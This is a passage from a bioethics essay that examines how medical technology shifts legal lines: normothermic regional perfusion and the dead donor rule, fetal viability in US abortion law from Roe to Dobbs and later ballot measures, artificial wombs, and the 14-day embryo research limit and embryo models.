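But the British answer still depends on people's intentions. A few minutes after the last pulse, some brain functions might still return if blood flow to the brain resumed. Surgeons prevent this by blocking the arteries, so the loss is permanent partly because of what they do. Their defenders can say that the patient or her family had already refused any attempt to restore the brain, and that the surgeons are respecting the refusal. That is a good ethical reason not to resuscitate her, but it does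 not establish that she has already died.

The British answer also depends on accepting that a human being is dead once the brain has permanently stopped working. If, as Shewmon argues, a body can be a living organism without a working brain, then thoraco-abdominal NRP may bring the body back to life, because the heart, lungs, liver and kidneys work together again, however well the surgeons have isolated the brain.

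### Blood in the wrong place

By 2024 HRSA was pressing the transplant network about a complaint that NRP had harmed patients. In September 2025 it directed the network to set up a working group on patient safety (HRSA, 2025). Its letter shows how little oversight there had been. A committee was planning to collect data on perfusion pump use, but the aim was to learn how well the organs performed in recipients. Twenty-nine recovery organisations had named 11 outside companies that helped them carry out NRP, only two of which were network members.

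On 21 November 2025 the network issued its safety notice, having verified reports that blood had reached donors' brains during NRP. This can happen when a clamp fails, when a donor's arteries follow an unusual course, or when blood flows around the blockage through smaller vessels. The network called these events extremely rare but gave no figures. There were still no national requirements for performing the procedure. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to HRSA, told NPR that her colleagues had seen "signs of life" in donors whose brains had received blood.

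Six months later, John Magee, the network's president, refined the advice in *A Message to the OPTN Community* (2026). He told surgeons not to give donors drugs that paralyse the muscles, because these would hide an attempt to breathe, which may be the first sign that blood has reached the brain. If a donor shows signs of life, the recovery team must return her at once to the doctors who had been treating her.

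OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) reports that the group's members disagreed in June about whether movements of the diaphragm necessarily mean that blood has reached the brain. Spinal cord reflexes might also produce them, and the members did not think existing research settled the matter. They agreed that the recovery team should not judge this itself, but should stop and let the patient's own clinicians reassess her. They did not want national policy to prescribe what those clinicians should do next. By that stage of a thoraco-abdominal operation, the surgeons have opened the patient's chest and cut the arteries to her head, so it is difficult to imagine what treatment could offer her beyond pain relief.

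The network's board approved the first national policy on NRP on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect on 6 December. According to NPR, the policy requires surgeons to both clamp and open the vessels that lead to the brain. It recommends against paralysing drugs, whereas Magee wrote in May that surgeons "must not" use them.

Morgan doubts that this protects donors much better than before, because critics say most surgeons already do both. She also objects that the board approved this first phase as an emergency measure before the public could comment on it. Magee had promised in May that any proposal on NRP would go through public comment, and people who raised ethical concerns about NRP during the earlier consultation on DCD were told they could do so later. Raymond Lynch, HRSA's director of transplantation, calls the policy an important first step and says that NRP is safe if surgeons do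 it properly. The possible risk to patients is a reason not to wait, but the emergency concerned blood reaching the brain, and a rule about clamps does not settle whether the donor is dead when the clamps work. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, told NPR that the policy puts "the cart before the horse" for this reason.

### Did surgeons keep the dead donor rule?

In ordinary donation after circulatory death (DCD), doctors arguably followed the existing standard for declaring death. They had long declared people dead without proving that resuscitation would fail, and transplant surgeons relied on that practice. Organ retrieval made the exact minute of death much more important and drew attention to the word "irreversible", but doctors were already reading that word loosely before organs were needed for transplants.

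The case is weaker with NRP. When declaring death, a doctor certifies that circulation has ceased for good. Once the pump is running, only circulation to the brain has ceased, so defenders have to narrow the criterion to the brain for the donor to still count as dead. The narrower criterion may well be the better one, and in Britain it is official. In the United States, surgeons adopted the procedure first, and defenders now use the narrower criterion to justify it under a statute whose drafters had avoided choosing between the heart and the brain. This looks more like adjusting the meaning of "dead" to protect the dead donor rule than like the rule limiting what surgeons may do.

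The safety precautions fit this interpretation, though they do not prove it. The network now plans for the possible return of donors to their doctors' care after they have been declared dead, which nobody does for a corpse, and it calls them "potential donor patients" in its notices. Defenders can fairly reply that any diagnosis may be wrong and that planning for a rare failure does not cast doubt on the successful cases. But most mistaken diagnoses are wrong from the start, while this declaration can be correct on the permanent reading when the doctor makes it and become false because of what the surgeons do next.

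Lawmakers could write the British definition into American law, but this would reopen the disputes that ended the last attempt at revision. Or they could keep the present definition and openly permit NRP as an exception to the dead donor rule, for patients who had agreed to it and whose life support had ended for reasons unrelated to donation. Surveys such as the one by Nair-Collins and colleagues suggest that many Americans might accept such an exception.

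Either course would depend on donors understanding what they are agreeing to. Some members of the working group doubted whether people who register as donors when they get a driving licence have considered that blood might reach their brains during the operation. The rules OPTN approved in August require staff who expect to use NRP to explain it to the patient or family, including the reason for it and the safeguards that keep blood from the brain. Staff must also mention that "select organ function will likely occur", but few relatives would guess from this phrase that the donor's heart may beat again.

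## Fetal viability as a legal line that moves with technology

Doctors' ability to keep premature babies alive has also helped determine how much protection the law gives a fetus. From 1973 to 2022, the Supreme Court read the US Constitution as letting states ban abortion only after viability, the stage at which a fetus could survive outside the womb. During those years, advances in newborn intensive care moved viability several weeks earlier, although fetuses developed no faster.

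### Quickening

An older legal line was quickening, the first fetal movement the pregnant woman feels, usually between the 16th and 18th week. According to the historical survey in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* (1973), English common law did not punish abortion before quickening. Henry de Bracton, writing in the thirteenth century, thought abortion after quickening was homicide, but Edward Coke called it "a great misprision, and no murder".

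Philosophers and theologians had long debated the timing of animation, the point at which a fetus becomes recognisably human or receives a soul. Before animation, they regarded the fetus as part of the mother. Christian theology placed animation at 40 days for a male and 80 days for a female, but nobody could observe it, and the figures had no empirical basis. The Court suggests that Bracton settled on quickening, when the mother first feels the fetus move, because of this uncertainty and perhaps because Aquinas counted movement among the first principles of life. Quickening was therefore evidence that a separate human being already existed. It came weeks after the supposed date of animation, so a court that relied on it was unlikely to punish a woman for destroying something without a soul.

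In 1859 a committee of the American Medical Association attacked this test, blaming the frequency of abortion partly on a belief, "even among mothers themselves", that the fetus is not alive before quickening. It attributed the law's defects to "mistaken and exploded medical dogmas". England had dropped the quickening distinction from its statutes in 1837, and most American states did so in the mid to late nineteenth century.

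The committee was right that a fetus is alive before anyone feels it move. But people had used that first felt movement, called quickening, to find out whether the fetus had a soul or was a separate human being, and physiology could not show when either became true. The physicians asked instead whether the fetus was biologically alive, which changed the concept behind the test as well as correcting the test.

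### Why *Roe* chose viability

The Texas law at issue in *Roe* banned abortion at every stage unless the woman's life was in danger. Texas argued that life begins at conception and that the state could protect it from then on. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide when life begins, since medicine, philosophy and theology had reached no agreement. It also held that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection, does not include the unborn, so a fetus did not become a legal person at viability.

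The Court balanced the woman's right to privacy against the state's interests in her health and in the potential life of the fetus. Both interests grew during pregnancy. For roughly the first three months, the decision belonged to the woman and her doctor, because an abortion in that period might be safer than giving birth. After that, the state could regulate abortion to protect her health. Once the fetus was viable, the state could ban abortion except where it was necessary to protect the woman's life or health.

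The Court defined a viable fetus as one that could potentially live outside the womb, "albeit with artificial aid". It placed viability at about 28 weeks, though it said this might happen as early as 24. It drew the line at viability because the fetus "then presumably has the capability of meaningful life outside the mother's womb". This reason nearly restates the definition. It describes what has changed by 28 weeks, but doesn't explain why the change should outweigh the woman's right.

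The Court did not need such a line to strike down a law that ignored the stages of pregnancy. Mills, Davis and Osborne recount in *Is Viability Dicta?* that Chief Justice John Roberts raised this point at a hearing nearly half a century later. He cited the private papers of Harry Blackmun, who wrote *Roe*, as evidence that Blackmun had regarded the viability line as dicta, meaning remarks that go beyond what a case requires. By the time of the hearing, nearly everyone treated the viability line as the core of the decision.

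### How far the line has moved

In the nineteenth century, a fetus may not have been viable until the 32nd or 33rd week. A standard obstetrics textbook of 1971 put viability at a weight of 1,000 grams, or about 28 weeks. By 2022, lawyers defending abortion rights put it at 23 or 24 weeks. Some hospitals now save infants born at 22 weeks, and a few born at 21 weeks have survived.

Survival rates at these ages depend heavily on which infants the researchers count. Some studies count every live birth, including infants whom nobody tried to save. Others count only those who received active treatment, such as help with breathing and intensive care. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants*, a study of births in the Australian state of New South Wales, gives both figures for survival to one year:

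| Week of birth | All live births | Actively treated infants |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 0% |
| 23 | 19.2% | 48.2% |
| 24 | 47.6% | 56.7% |
| 25 | 73.9% | 75.5% |

At 25 weeks, treated infants survived at almost the same rate as all live-born infants, because doctors treated nearly everyone who had a chance. At 23 weeks, treated infants survived two and a half times as often. This gap overstates the effect of treatment, since doctors probably tried hardest with the infants who looked strongest, but an infant of this age cannot survive without treatment.

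Survival among American infants born at 22 weeks has improved more slowly than some comparisons suggest. The review *Artificial Womb Technology for Extremely Premature Neonates* describes a rise from 10.9 per cent in 2013–2018 to 36.1 per cent in 2022, but the earlier figure appears to include all live births and the later one only infants whom doctors tried to resuscitate. For that group, *Outcomes of Infants Born at 21 Weeks' Gestational Age* reports survival of 23 per cent in 2006–2011 and 30 to 35 per cent in the cohorts since 2013. According to the review, only 6.2 per cent of infants born at 22 weeks survived without disability, compared with 40.9 per cent at 25 weeks.

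Other countries have gone further. In Sweden, survival at 22 weeks rose from 10 per cent in 2004–2007 to 39 per cent in 2014–2019, as doctors treated more of these infants. *Determinants of survival in extremely preterm infants born at 22–23 weeks* reports that, among infants resuscitated in Japan in 2018–2020, 63 per cent of those born at 22 weeks survived, as did 80 per cent of those born at 23. Japanese doctors tried to resuscitate 85 per cent of infants born at 22 weeks, so slightly more than half of those born alive at that age must have survived.

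Much of the variation comes from decisions about whether to attempt intensive care. *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Resource Use for Infants at 22 Weeks' Gestation* reports that some American hospitals give no intensive care at 22 weeks, while others give it to nearly every live-born infant. Professional bodies used to advise against it, but between 2014 and 2016 they began to support it when the family wants it. *Risk factors of early mortality within 72 hours of birth in neonates* notes that care aimed at survival at 22 weeks tripled in England and Wales between 2018–19 and 2020–21, and that more infants went home alive.

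If a hospital never treats infants born near the limit of viability, none of them will survive there, and its staff may take this as proof that treatment is futile. How often this happens is hard to measure. Silva, Shukla and colleagues (2023) studied 41,707 such infants in the United States in *Association of Active Postnatal Care With Infant Survival Among Periviable Infants*. Regions that treated more of them tended to have better survival at 22 weeks, but the correlation was moderate, so the skill of the staff and the health of the mothers probably also matter.

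Infants born at 22 weeks could have the same lungs, brain and weight but different chances of survival, depending on where and when they are born. At the University of Iowa's hospital, 41 of the 62 infants of this age whom staff tried to resuscitate between 2014 and 2024 survived, which suggests that an infant treated this way there will probably live. In New South Wales, even the actively treated infants of this age in the study died within a year, though there may have been few of them. At an American hospital that offers only comfort care, the infant will die, whatever its chances might have been elsewhere. In 1973, doctors considered survival before 28 weeks unusual, so almost nobody would have called a fetus viable at 22 weeks.

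Viability depends on what treatment people have developed and on whether the local hospital is willing to provide it. Donation after circulatory death raised a similar difficulty, because whether a heart had stopped permanently depended partly on whether anyone would restart it.

### A collision course, a defence and a rejection

About ten years after *Roe*, in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health*, the Supreme Court struck down a rule in Akron, Ohio, that required all abortions after the first trimester to be performed in hospitals, because such abortions had become safe enough to do elsewhere. In her dissent, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983) wrote that *Roe* was "on a collision course with itself" because medicine was moving both of its lines. Safer abortion moved the point at which a state could regulate for the woman's health later in pregnancy, while better care of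 premature infants moved viability earlier.

If the two lines crossed, a state could ban an abortion to protect the fetus at a stage when it still could not regulate the same operation to protect the woman. This would be absurd, because *Roe* had assumed that the power to protect the woman would come first. O'Connor also expected viability in the first trimester "in the not too distant future", but the change has been slower than she predicted, and more than forty years later the limit is still in the second trimester.

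Her second objection did not depend on technology. A fetus has the potential to become a child from the first weeks, so if the state's interest is in potential life, she saw no reason for that interest to become decisive only at viability. This is a strong argument against *Roe*'s wording. Supporters of the viability line can answer that they care about something other than potential, but the Court did not identify it in *Roe*.

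In 1992 O'Connor and two other justices wrote the controlling opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which kept viability and discarded the rest of *Roe*'s timetable. States could now regulate earlier in pregnancy, as long as they did not place an undue burden on the woman's choice. Viability was now the only moving line, so it could no longer collide with another.

The justices also wrote that viability was a sound line whether it fell at 28 weeks, at 23 to 24, or "at some moment even slightly earlier". In their view, the state could protect a fetus's independent existence once it could live outside the womb, whenever that was. They added that no other line was more workable, and that a woman who had not acted before viability had, in a broad sense, consented to the state's intervention.

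This defence depends on the word "slightly". A shift from 28 to 23 weeks still leaves most women time to discover a pregnancy and decide what to do. If viability reached ten weeks, many would have had little time, and nobody could fairly infer consent from their failure to act. The argument from fairness therefore supports viability as the legal line only while it comes late in pregnancy, and *Casey* offered no protection if it came early.

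In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled both decisions and returned abortion to the states. Its holding that the Constitution contains no right to abortion did not depend on viability, but the majority also wrote that the viability line "makes no sense". It asked how a state could have a compelling interest in a fetus of 26 weeks today but not in an identical fetus in 1973, and why a fetus should lose its status when the woman travels from a city with advanced hospitals to a remote area. No one had established whether a 10, 25 or 50 per cent chance of survival made a fetus viable.

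A fetus of 23 weeks would show how viability has shifted better than one of 26 weeks, because *Roe* already allowed that a fetus might be viable at 24. Fifty years ago, babies born at 23 weeks had almost no chance of surviving. More recently, about half of those whom doctors in New South Wales treated were alive a year later.

### What the line might be for

The majority's question about the remote area is hard to answer if viability measures how much a fetus matters in itself, but much easier if viability describes the fetus's dependence on the pregnant woman. Before viability, only she can keep the fetus alive, and she has to do it with her body. After viability, other people could take over. On this reading, *Casey*'s phrase about independent existence makes sense, and the line should depend on hospitals and machines because they determine whether anyone else can keep the fetus alive.

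But the law then let the state require a woman to continue her pregnancy from roughly the moment when her help stopped being indispensable. This is odd, because if others can take over, one would expect her to gain the right to hand the fetus over through an early delivery. Defenders can reply that an infant delivered at 24 weeks faces a high risk of death or disability, which a few more months in the womb would spare it. That is a good reason to delay delivery, but it concerns the child's future health and has little to do with whether the fetus could exist separately.

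Viability may instead have mattered because it gave women enough time. In their dissent in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan defended it as a balance between the state's interest in fetal life and the woman's liberty. The compromise was reasonably successful, but each time doctors learned to save infants born earlier, states could ban abortion earlier without giving women anything in return.

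If the aim is to give women time to decide, lawmakers could protect that time more directly by fixing a number of weeks. Roberts (2022), in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, took roughly this approach. He agreed that Mississippi could ban most abortions after 15 weeks, but would have decided only whether every ban before viability was unconstitutional. In his view, any right to abortion had to last long enough to give a woman a reasonable opportunity to choose, and 15 weeks was enough. The majority objected that he had not explained why the right should end once reasonable women had made up their minds. The objection is fair, because the need for time is a reason not to draw the line too early, but it doesn't explain why there must be a line at all.

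A third possibility is that people used survival as a rough sign of development. A fetus that could survive outside the womb in 1973 had a much more mature brain and lungs than one in early pregnancy. Someone who thinks a fetus gains moral importance when it can feel something might therefore have accepted viability as a convenient approximation. Modern intensive care makes the approximation worse, because an infant's survival at 22 weeks depends heavily on the hospital, and better care doesn't change what a fetus of that age can feel. A person with this view should want lawmakers to stop moving the line and tie it to a stage of brain development. Like quickening, viability would then be a test that people kept using after it had stopped tracking what they cared about.

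*Casey* allowed the viability line to move with medicine. Of the opinion's arguments for the line, only the one that a viable fetus can exist separately from the woman clearly supports this. The opinion also appealed to fairness to the woman, which is a reason to keep the line where it was. The justices did not have to choose between these arguments as long as viability moved by only a few weeks.

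### Leaving out extraordinary measures

Since 2022, voters in several states have written viability into their constitutions, often with a definition that makes it less sensitive to technology. Under Michigan's 2022 amendment, a fetus is viable when the health professional treating the patient judges that it has a significant likelihood of sustained survival outside the uterus without extraordinary medical measures. Arizona and Missouri adopted almost the same wording in 2024. Ohio's 2023 amendment refers to survival with reasonable measures.

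*Roe* counted survival with artificial aid as viability, so these definitions exclude some of the help that *Roe* allowed. Under such an amendment, fetuses at 22 weeks do not become viable just because a hospital can save one in three infants born at that age by using every machine it has. The phrase "significant likelihood" also partly addresses the question about percentages in *Dobbs*, although it leaves the professional to judge what percentage is enough.

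The word "extraordinary" is harder to apply. All infants born at 22 or 23 weeks need intensive care, and most need a ventilator. If a ventilator counts as extraordinary, viability comes much later than most people suppose. If it does not, the definition excludes only treatments that are still unusual, which doctors may consider ordinary in twenty years. Pope Pius XII's distinction between ordinary and extraordinary treatment, which the Harvard committee cited in 1968, has the same weakness. The amendments therefore slow the line's movement but probably cannot stop it.

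They also suggest that their drafters saw viability partly as a way to preserve the time women had to choose abortion under *Roe* and *Casey*. If only separate existence mattered, it would be irrelevant whether an infant needed ordinary or extraordinary help to survive, and there would be less reason to exclude the most advanced treatment. The drafters kept the word "viability" but adjusted its criterion to protect that time.

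Voters do not always choose viability as the legal line. WHEC's *Abortion rights ballot measures pass in 7 states, fail in 3 others* reports that in 2024 Nebraska voters rejected an amendment protecting abortion until viability and approved a competing one that bans most abortions after the first trimester. In Florida, a viability amendment won 57 per cent of the vote with nearly all ballots counted, but it needed 60 per cent to pass.

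Four states voted on abortion in November 2026. Nevada voters approved a right to abortion until viability for the second time, as the state requires for constitutional amendments. MundoNow's *Abortion Rights 2026* (2026) places the Nevada line at around 22 to 24 weeks. Missouri voters rejected an amendment that would have restored a ban with few exceptions, so abortion remains protected there until viability. Idaho voters rejected a measure to create abortion rights in state law. The New Republic's *3 Out of 4 States With Abortion on Ballot* (2026) gives the winning share as 63 per cent in Nevada, 55 per cent in Missouri and 56 per cent in Idaho. The Rio Times' *Voters Back Abortion Rights, Veto Trump Map* (2026) puts Missouri at 56 per cent and cautions that all such figures were unofficial.

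Virginia instead set its line by trimester. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) reports that about 62 per cent of Virginians approved an amendment that protects abortion during the first two trimesters, and afterwards in certain cases. The second trimester ends at about 27 or 28 weeks, close to where *Roe* placed viability in 1973. Because this line depends on the length of the pregnancy, better incubators will not move it, and nobody has to estimate whether a particular fetus would survive.

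These votes are weak evidence of what people think about viability itself. Most voters were probably deciding whether abortion should be available, and the wording didn't let them say whether a new kind of ventilator should change when it is legal. The votes do show that many people will accept viability as a legal line even after the Supreme Court called it senseless.

### Neither fetus nor newborn

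*Roe* mentioned artificial wombs in 1973, but only as a problem for the view that life begins at conception. Artificial wombs are at least as much of a problem for the viability standard. If "artificial aid" included a machine that could support a fetus from the earliest weeks, every fetus would be viable, and viability could no longer separate early pregnancy from late pregnancy.

Existing devices are far from this. In 2017 Emily Partridge and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in sealed bags of fluid. The lambs were about as developed as a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks. Each lamb's heart pumped blood through its umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. This let its lungs go on developing in fluid, whereas a ventilator forces air into lungs that are not ready for it. The researchers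 said they wanted to improve outcomes for infants whom hospitals already treat, not to make survival possible earlier.

In September 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration asked a panel of outside advisers what evidence would justify a first trial of artificial wombs in human infants and how researchers should protect participants. The later review that reported American survival rates still dealt with results from animals. It focused on brain development, because a device that keeps an infant alive but damages its brain would be little improvement on a ventilator.

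Even a device for infants born at 23 weeks would raise the question of how to classify the human being inside it. The legal scholar Elizabeth Chloe Romanis argued in 2018 that it would be neither a fetus nor a newborn, and proposed the word "gestateling". It would have left the woman's body, so doctors could treat it without touching her. But it would not yet have taken a breath, and it would still live in fluid, get oxygen through its umbilical cord and develop as a fetus does.

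The philosopher Nick Colgrove replied that such a being has been born, since birth means leaving the mother's body, and that it is a newborn in an unusual incubator. This view has the advantage of giving it the full protection of the law at once, so doctors who wanted to switch off the machine would have to justify it as they would for any other patient in intensive care. The old common-law rule that only a child "born alive" can be a victim of homicide is harder to reconcile with this view, because courts applying it have looked for signs such as breathing, which the device is designed to postpone.

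Colgrove's answer seems better for most purposes. The main reason to treat a fetus differently from a newborn is that anything done to the fetus is also done to the woman carrying it, which is no longer true once the fetus is in the machine. The same reasoning covers an embryo that has never been inside a woman only if what matters is being outside a woman's body, rather than having left one.

The harder problem is whether a state may require a woman to have her fetus transferred to an artificial womb. In her 1971 essay *A Defense of Abortion*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished a right to stop supporting a fetus with one's body from a right to ensure its death. Before viability the difference had little practical effect, because ending the pregnancy always ended the fetus's life. An artificial womb that worked early enough would let the fetus survive the end of the pregnancy,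 as the ventilator let the heart keep beating after the brain had stopped working. A state could then say that it was protecting the fetus without forcing the woman to remain pregnant, but it would have to make her undergo the transfer surgery and become the parent of a child she had decided not to have.

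## Embryos, embryo models and legal personhood

Doctors have kept human embryos alive outside the body since the 1970s. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), they collect a woman's eggs, fertilise them in a dish and transfer one or more of the resulting embryos to her uterus a few days later. The first child conceived this way was born in England in July 1978. Doctors often create more embryos than they can use at once, and the rest can be frozen, studied or thrown away. Before IVF, laws covered pregnant women, fetuses and newborn children, but not embryos outside the body.

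In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee published its conclusions in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report. British law at the time protected an embryo in the womb for particular purposes without treating it as a legal person. Abortion was a crime unless it met certain conditions, and a child born with a disability could sometimes claim damages for an injury suffered before birth.

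The committee proposed similarly limited rules for embryos in dishes and freezers. Nobody would own an embryo, but for up to ten years the couple could decide what happened to it. If they disagreed, the authority storing it would decide. A child who was still a frozen embryo when the father died would not inherit from him.

Warnock's committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo instead of trying to say when an embryo becomes a person. It thought the second question looked factual but that every answer mixed facts with moral judgements. It concluded that an embryo should have a special status and some legal protection, though less than a child or an adult. The committee made this moral choice openly, whereas the Harvard committee of 1968 had presented its decision about brain death as a medical one. A later discovery about embryos could not refute the Warnock committee's choice as easily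 as Shewmon's cases refuted the theory behind brain death.

### Why fourteen days

Most of the sixteen members accepted embryo research, which had made IVF possible and might improve the treatment of infertility and inherited disease. Three opposed all of it. Four others would have allowed research on embryos left over from treatment but not on embryos created for research. The majority permitted both, under licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time frozen. Using an embryo for research after that would be a crime.

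The committee based the limit on the appearance of the primitive streak. When the embryo begins to attach to the uterus, on about the sixth day, it is a hollow ball with a clump of cells inside. The wall of the ball helps to form the placenta, and a flat disc develops within the clump. On the fourteenth or fifteenth day, cells heap up at one end of the disc and form the streak. Occasionally two streaks form, which can result in identical twins, but twins cannot arise after this stage. The committee therefore took the streak as the start of the embryo's development as an individual. Before then, one embryo might still become two people, so it is hard to identify it with either of them.

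Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the choice of the primitive streak to a meeting on 9 November 1983. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* traces the older 14-day limit to a 1979 US health department report that never became law.

The argument from twinning is weaker than its influence suggests. A flatworm can divide but is one organism until it does, and the same may be true of an embryo. *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos?*, published by the British fertility charity PET, calls twinning an odd reason for the rule, since no individual can result from an embryo used in research anyway. The committee also reported that the main objection to research was that each embryo is a potential human being. That objection applies equally on the tenth day and the sixteenth.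 The charity's article adds that many people seem to mistake the primitive streak for the beginning of the nervous system, which appears a few days later.

The committee knew that development is continuous, with no obvious biological stopping point, but it wrote that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, and other bodies wanted to stop when the embryo had finished implanting, at about 13 days. People who worried only about pain could have accepted three weeks or more. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock's later explanation that the law needed a clear limit and that "everyone can count up to 14". She denied that the committee had chosen the number arbitrarily. The committee seems to have used biology to narrow the choice to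 a few days, then picked an exact day because inspectors needed a rule they could enforce.

### The word "pre-embryo"

In the years after the report, some supporters of research, including the committee's embryologist, Anne McLaren, began to call the embryo before the streak a "pre-embryo". The word has a biological basis, since many of the early cells form the placenta and membranes, and the part that becomes the fetus is recognisable only once the disc and streak have appeared. Opponents complained that scientists had learned nothing new about these cells and had renamed them to make research sound more acceptable. The Warnock report had used "embryo" from fertilisation onwards, and so did Parliament when it wrote the 14-day limit into law in 1990.

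The opponents were probably right that the word "pre-embryo" was meant to reassure, but supporters of research gained little in law from it. The British rules allowed research on embryos under their ordinary name, whereas the rules on taking hearts depend on the word "dead". Some American lawyers still use "pre-embryo". *In Alabama, Pre-Embryos Are Extrauterine Children Under the State's Wrongful Death Statute*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, uses it for frozen embryos that a court had just declared to be children.

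### Growing embryos for longer

For more than 25 years the 14-day limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish that long. In 2016 scientists reached 13 days, according to PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK*. The IVF specialist Simon Fishel, quoted by BioEdge, wanted the limit extended to around 28 days and expected enormous medical benefits. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, the Cambridge biologist who had grown the embryos, also saw benefits but wanted no change without agreement among the public, ethicists and scientists.

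In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists in many countries follow, opened the way to research on human embryos beyond 14 days. PET's *New embryo and stem cell research guidelines* points out that this could not change British law. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), later recommended extending the legal limit to 28 days, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. The HFEA records that it considered objections from people who oppose all embryo research and from others who think scientists should first learn more from the 14 days they already have.

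No discovery has undermined the committee's reasons for 14 days. The primitive streak still appears at about the same time, and twinning still ends then. But researchers now give up more knowledge by obeying the rule, for example about miscarriage and infertility. A 28-day limit would need a different justification, because it falls after the neural tube begins to close on day 22 or 23. In 1984 the committee had described the start of that closure as one possible limit for people concerned about pain, although it thought the nervous system began to function much later.

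Evidence about public opinion is mixed. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports a study in which participants largely backed a longer limit, while the campaign group Right To Life UK says most people who answered the regulator's consultation on the law opposed one. Consultation respondents choose to take part, so their answers are better evidence of how strongly opponents feel than of how many there are.

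PoliticsHome noted that the British government was slow to respond to the regulator's proposals for reform. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, began its own review, and in July 2026 the HFEA expected a report that autumn (HFEA, 2026). In early December the Council was still inviting people, in its *Public dialogue*, to consider whether it was time to revisit the rule.

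The Netherlands recently changed its law on embryo research but kept the 14-day limit. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that in November the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos solely for research. Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which are too developed for studying what happens just after fertilisation. Opponents objected to creating human life in order to destroy it, much as four members of Warnock's committee had.

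### Defining an embryo by what it can become

Researchers can also grow stem-cell-based embryo models, which imitate early embryos but are made without an egg or sperm. The 14-day limit does not suit these models, because there is no fertilisation to count from and a model may start out resembling an embryo that is already several days old.

Some legal definitions of an embryo depend on how it was created. Live Science's *Should we rethink our legal definition of a human embryo?* describes one that excludes current embryo models. If a law's definition requires fertilisation, the law would not protect an embryo model, even if improvements allowed the model to develop into a baby.

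*An ethical framework for human embryology with embryo models* (Rivron, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining an embryo as a group of human cells that could form a fetus if given support that performs the functions of the placenta, yolk sac and uterus. In Scimex's *Is it time to rethink how we define a human embryo?*, Rivron describes this as a focus on "what it can become rather than how it came to be".

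An embryo model might contain embryo-like cells and cells resembling those that form the placenta and yolk sac, and look much like a two-week-old embryo. Under the proposal, researchers would decide whether it counts as an embryo by judging whether it could become a fetus if it had everything a uterus normally supplies, not by its appearance or origin. The Genetic Literacy Project takes this to mean development equivalent to eight weeks of pregnancy. Transferring the model to a woman's uterus is forbidden everywhere, so researchers must rely partly on tests in animals. Rivron says in GEN's *New Definition of Embryo, Embryo Models Proposed* that even the most complete mouse models failed to produce newborn mice when transferred to a mouse's uterus. The human model therefore probably does not count as an embryo, though a later version might once it passed what Rivron and colleagues call a tipping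 point.

This definition preserves the moral point of "embryo" fairly well. Most people who object to embryo research are concerned about what an embryo could become, so an embryo model with the same potential should raise the same objection. Unlike viability, this potential does not depend on the equipment at the nearest hospital, because the definition already assumes the support that a uterus would give.

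But many embryos made by ordinary fertilisation have defects that would stop them from ever becoming a fetus. Read strictly, the definition would exclude these embryos, which British law now protects. It might also let researchers avoid the limit by disabling a gene that a model needs for further development. Some people would welcome this as a way to do research without destroying a potential person, while others would say the researchers had damaged an embryo so that they could call it something else.

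Regulators can control embryo models without deciding which of them are embryos. The 2021 guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) separated "integrated" models, which include cells like those of the placenta, from "non-integrated" ones, and required stricter oversight of the integrated kind. In 2025 the ISSCR dropped the distinction. It now requires all three-dimensional models to have a scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight, and it prohibits putting one in a uterus or growing one in the laboratory to the point where it might be viable. One reason for the change, according to PET's *Complexity without ethics*, is that some supposedly non-integrated models had developed advanced structures. But the distinction had given researchers and the public a clear reason for treating some models more like embryos than others. *A two-tier framework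 for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) proposes to restore some of that clarity with two levels of oversight and a single fixed ethical limit.

### Frozen embryos as children in Alabama

Judges in Alabama extended the protection of embryos by applying the old word "child" to them. Three couples had embryos in storage at a fertility clinic in Mobile. In December 2020 a patient from the adjoining hospital wandered in through an unsecured door and picked up several of them. The extreme cold burned the patient's hand, and the embryos fell to the floor and died.

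The couples sued under an 1872 statute that lets parents claim punitive damages when someone wrongfully or negligently causes the death of their "minor child". The trial court dismissed these claims, ruling that frozen embryos were not children. A majority of the Alabama Supreme Court disagreed in *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024).

The majority started from earlier decisions that had applied the statute to unborn children at every stage of pregnancy, even before viability. The clinic did not challenge those decisions, and it accepted that an unborn child is a human being from fertilisation. The judges therefore thought they had to decide only whether the statute made an exception for unborn children outside a uterus, and they found none. Dictionaries, including one from 1864, showed that "child" could include the unborn. Even if the word were ambiguous, the judges said,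 they would have to favour the embryos, because voters had added the sanctity of unborn life to the state constitution in 2018. They left the clinic's warnings about the cost of IVF to the legislature.

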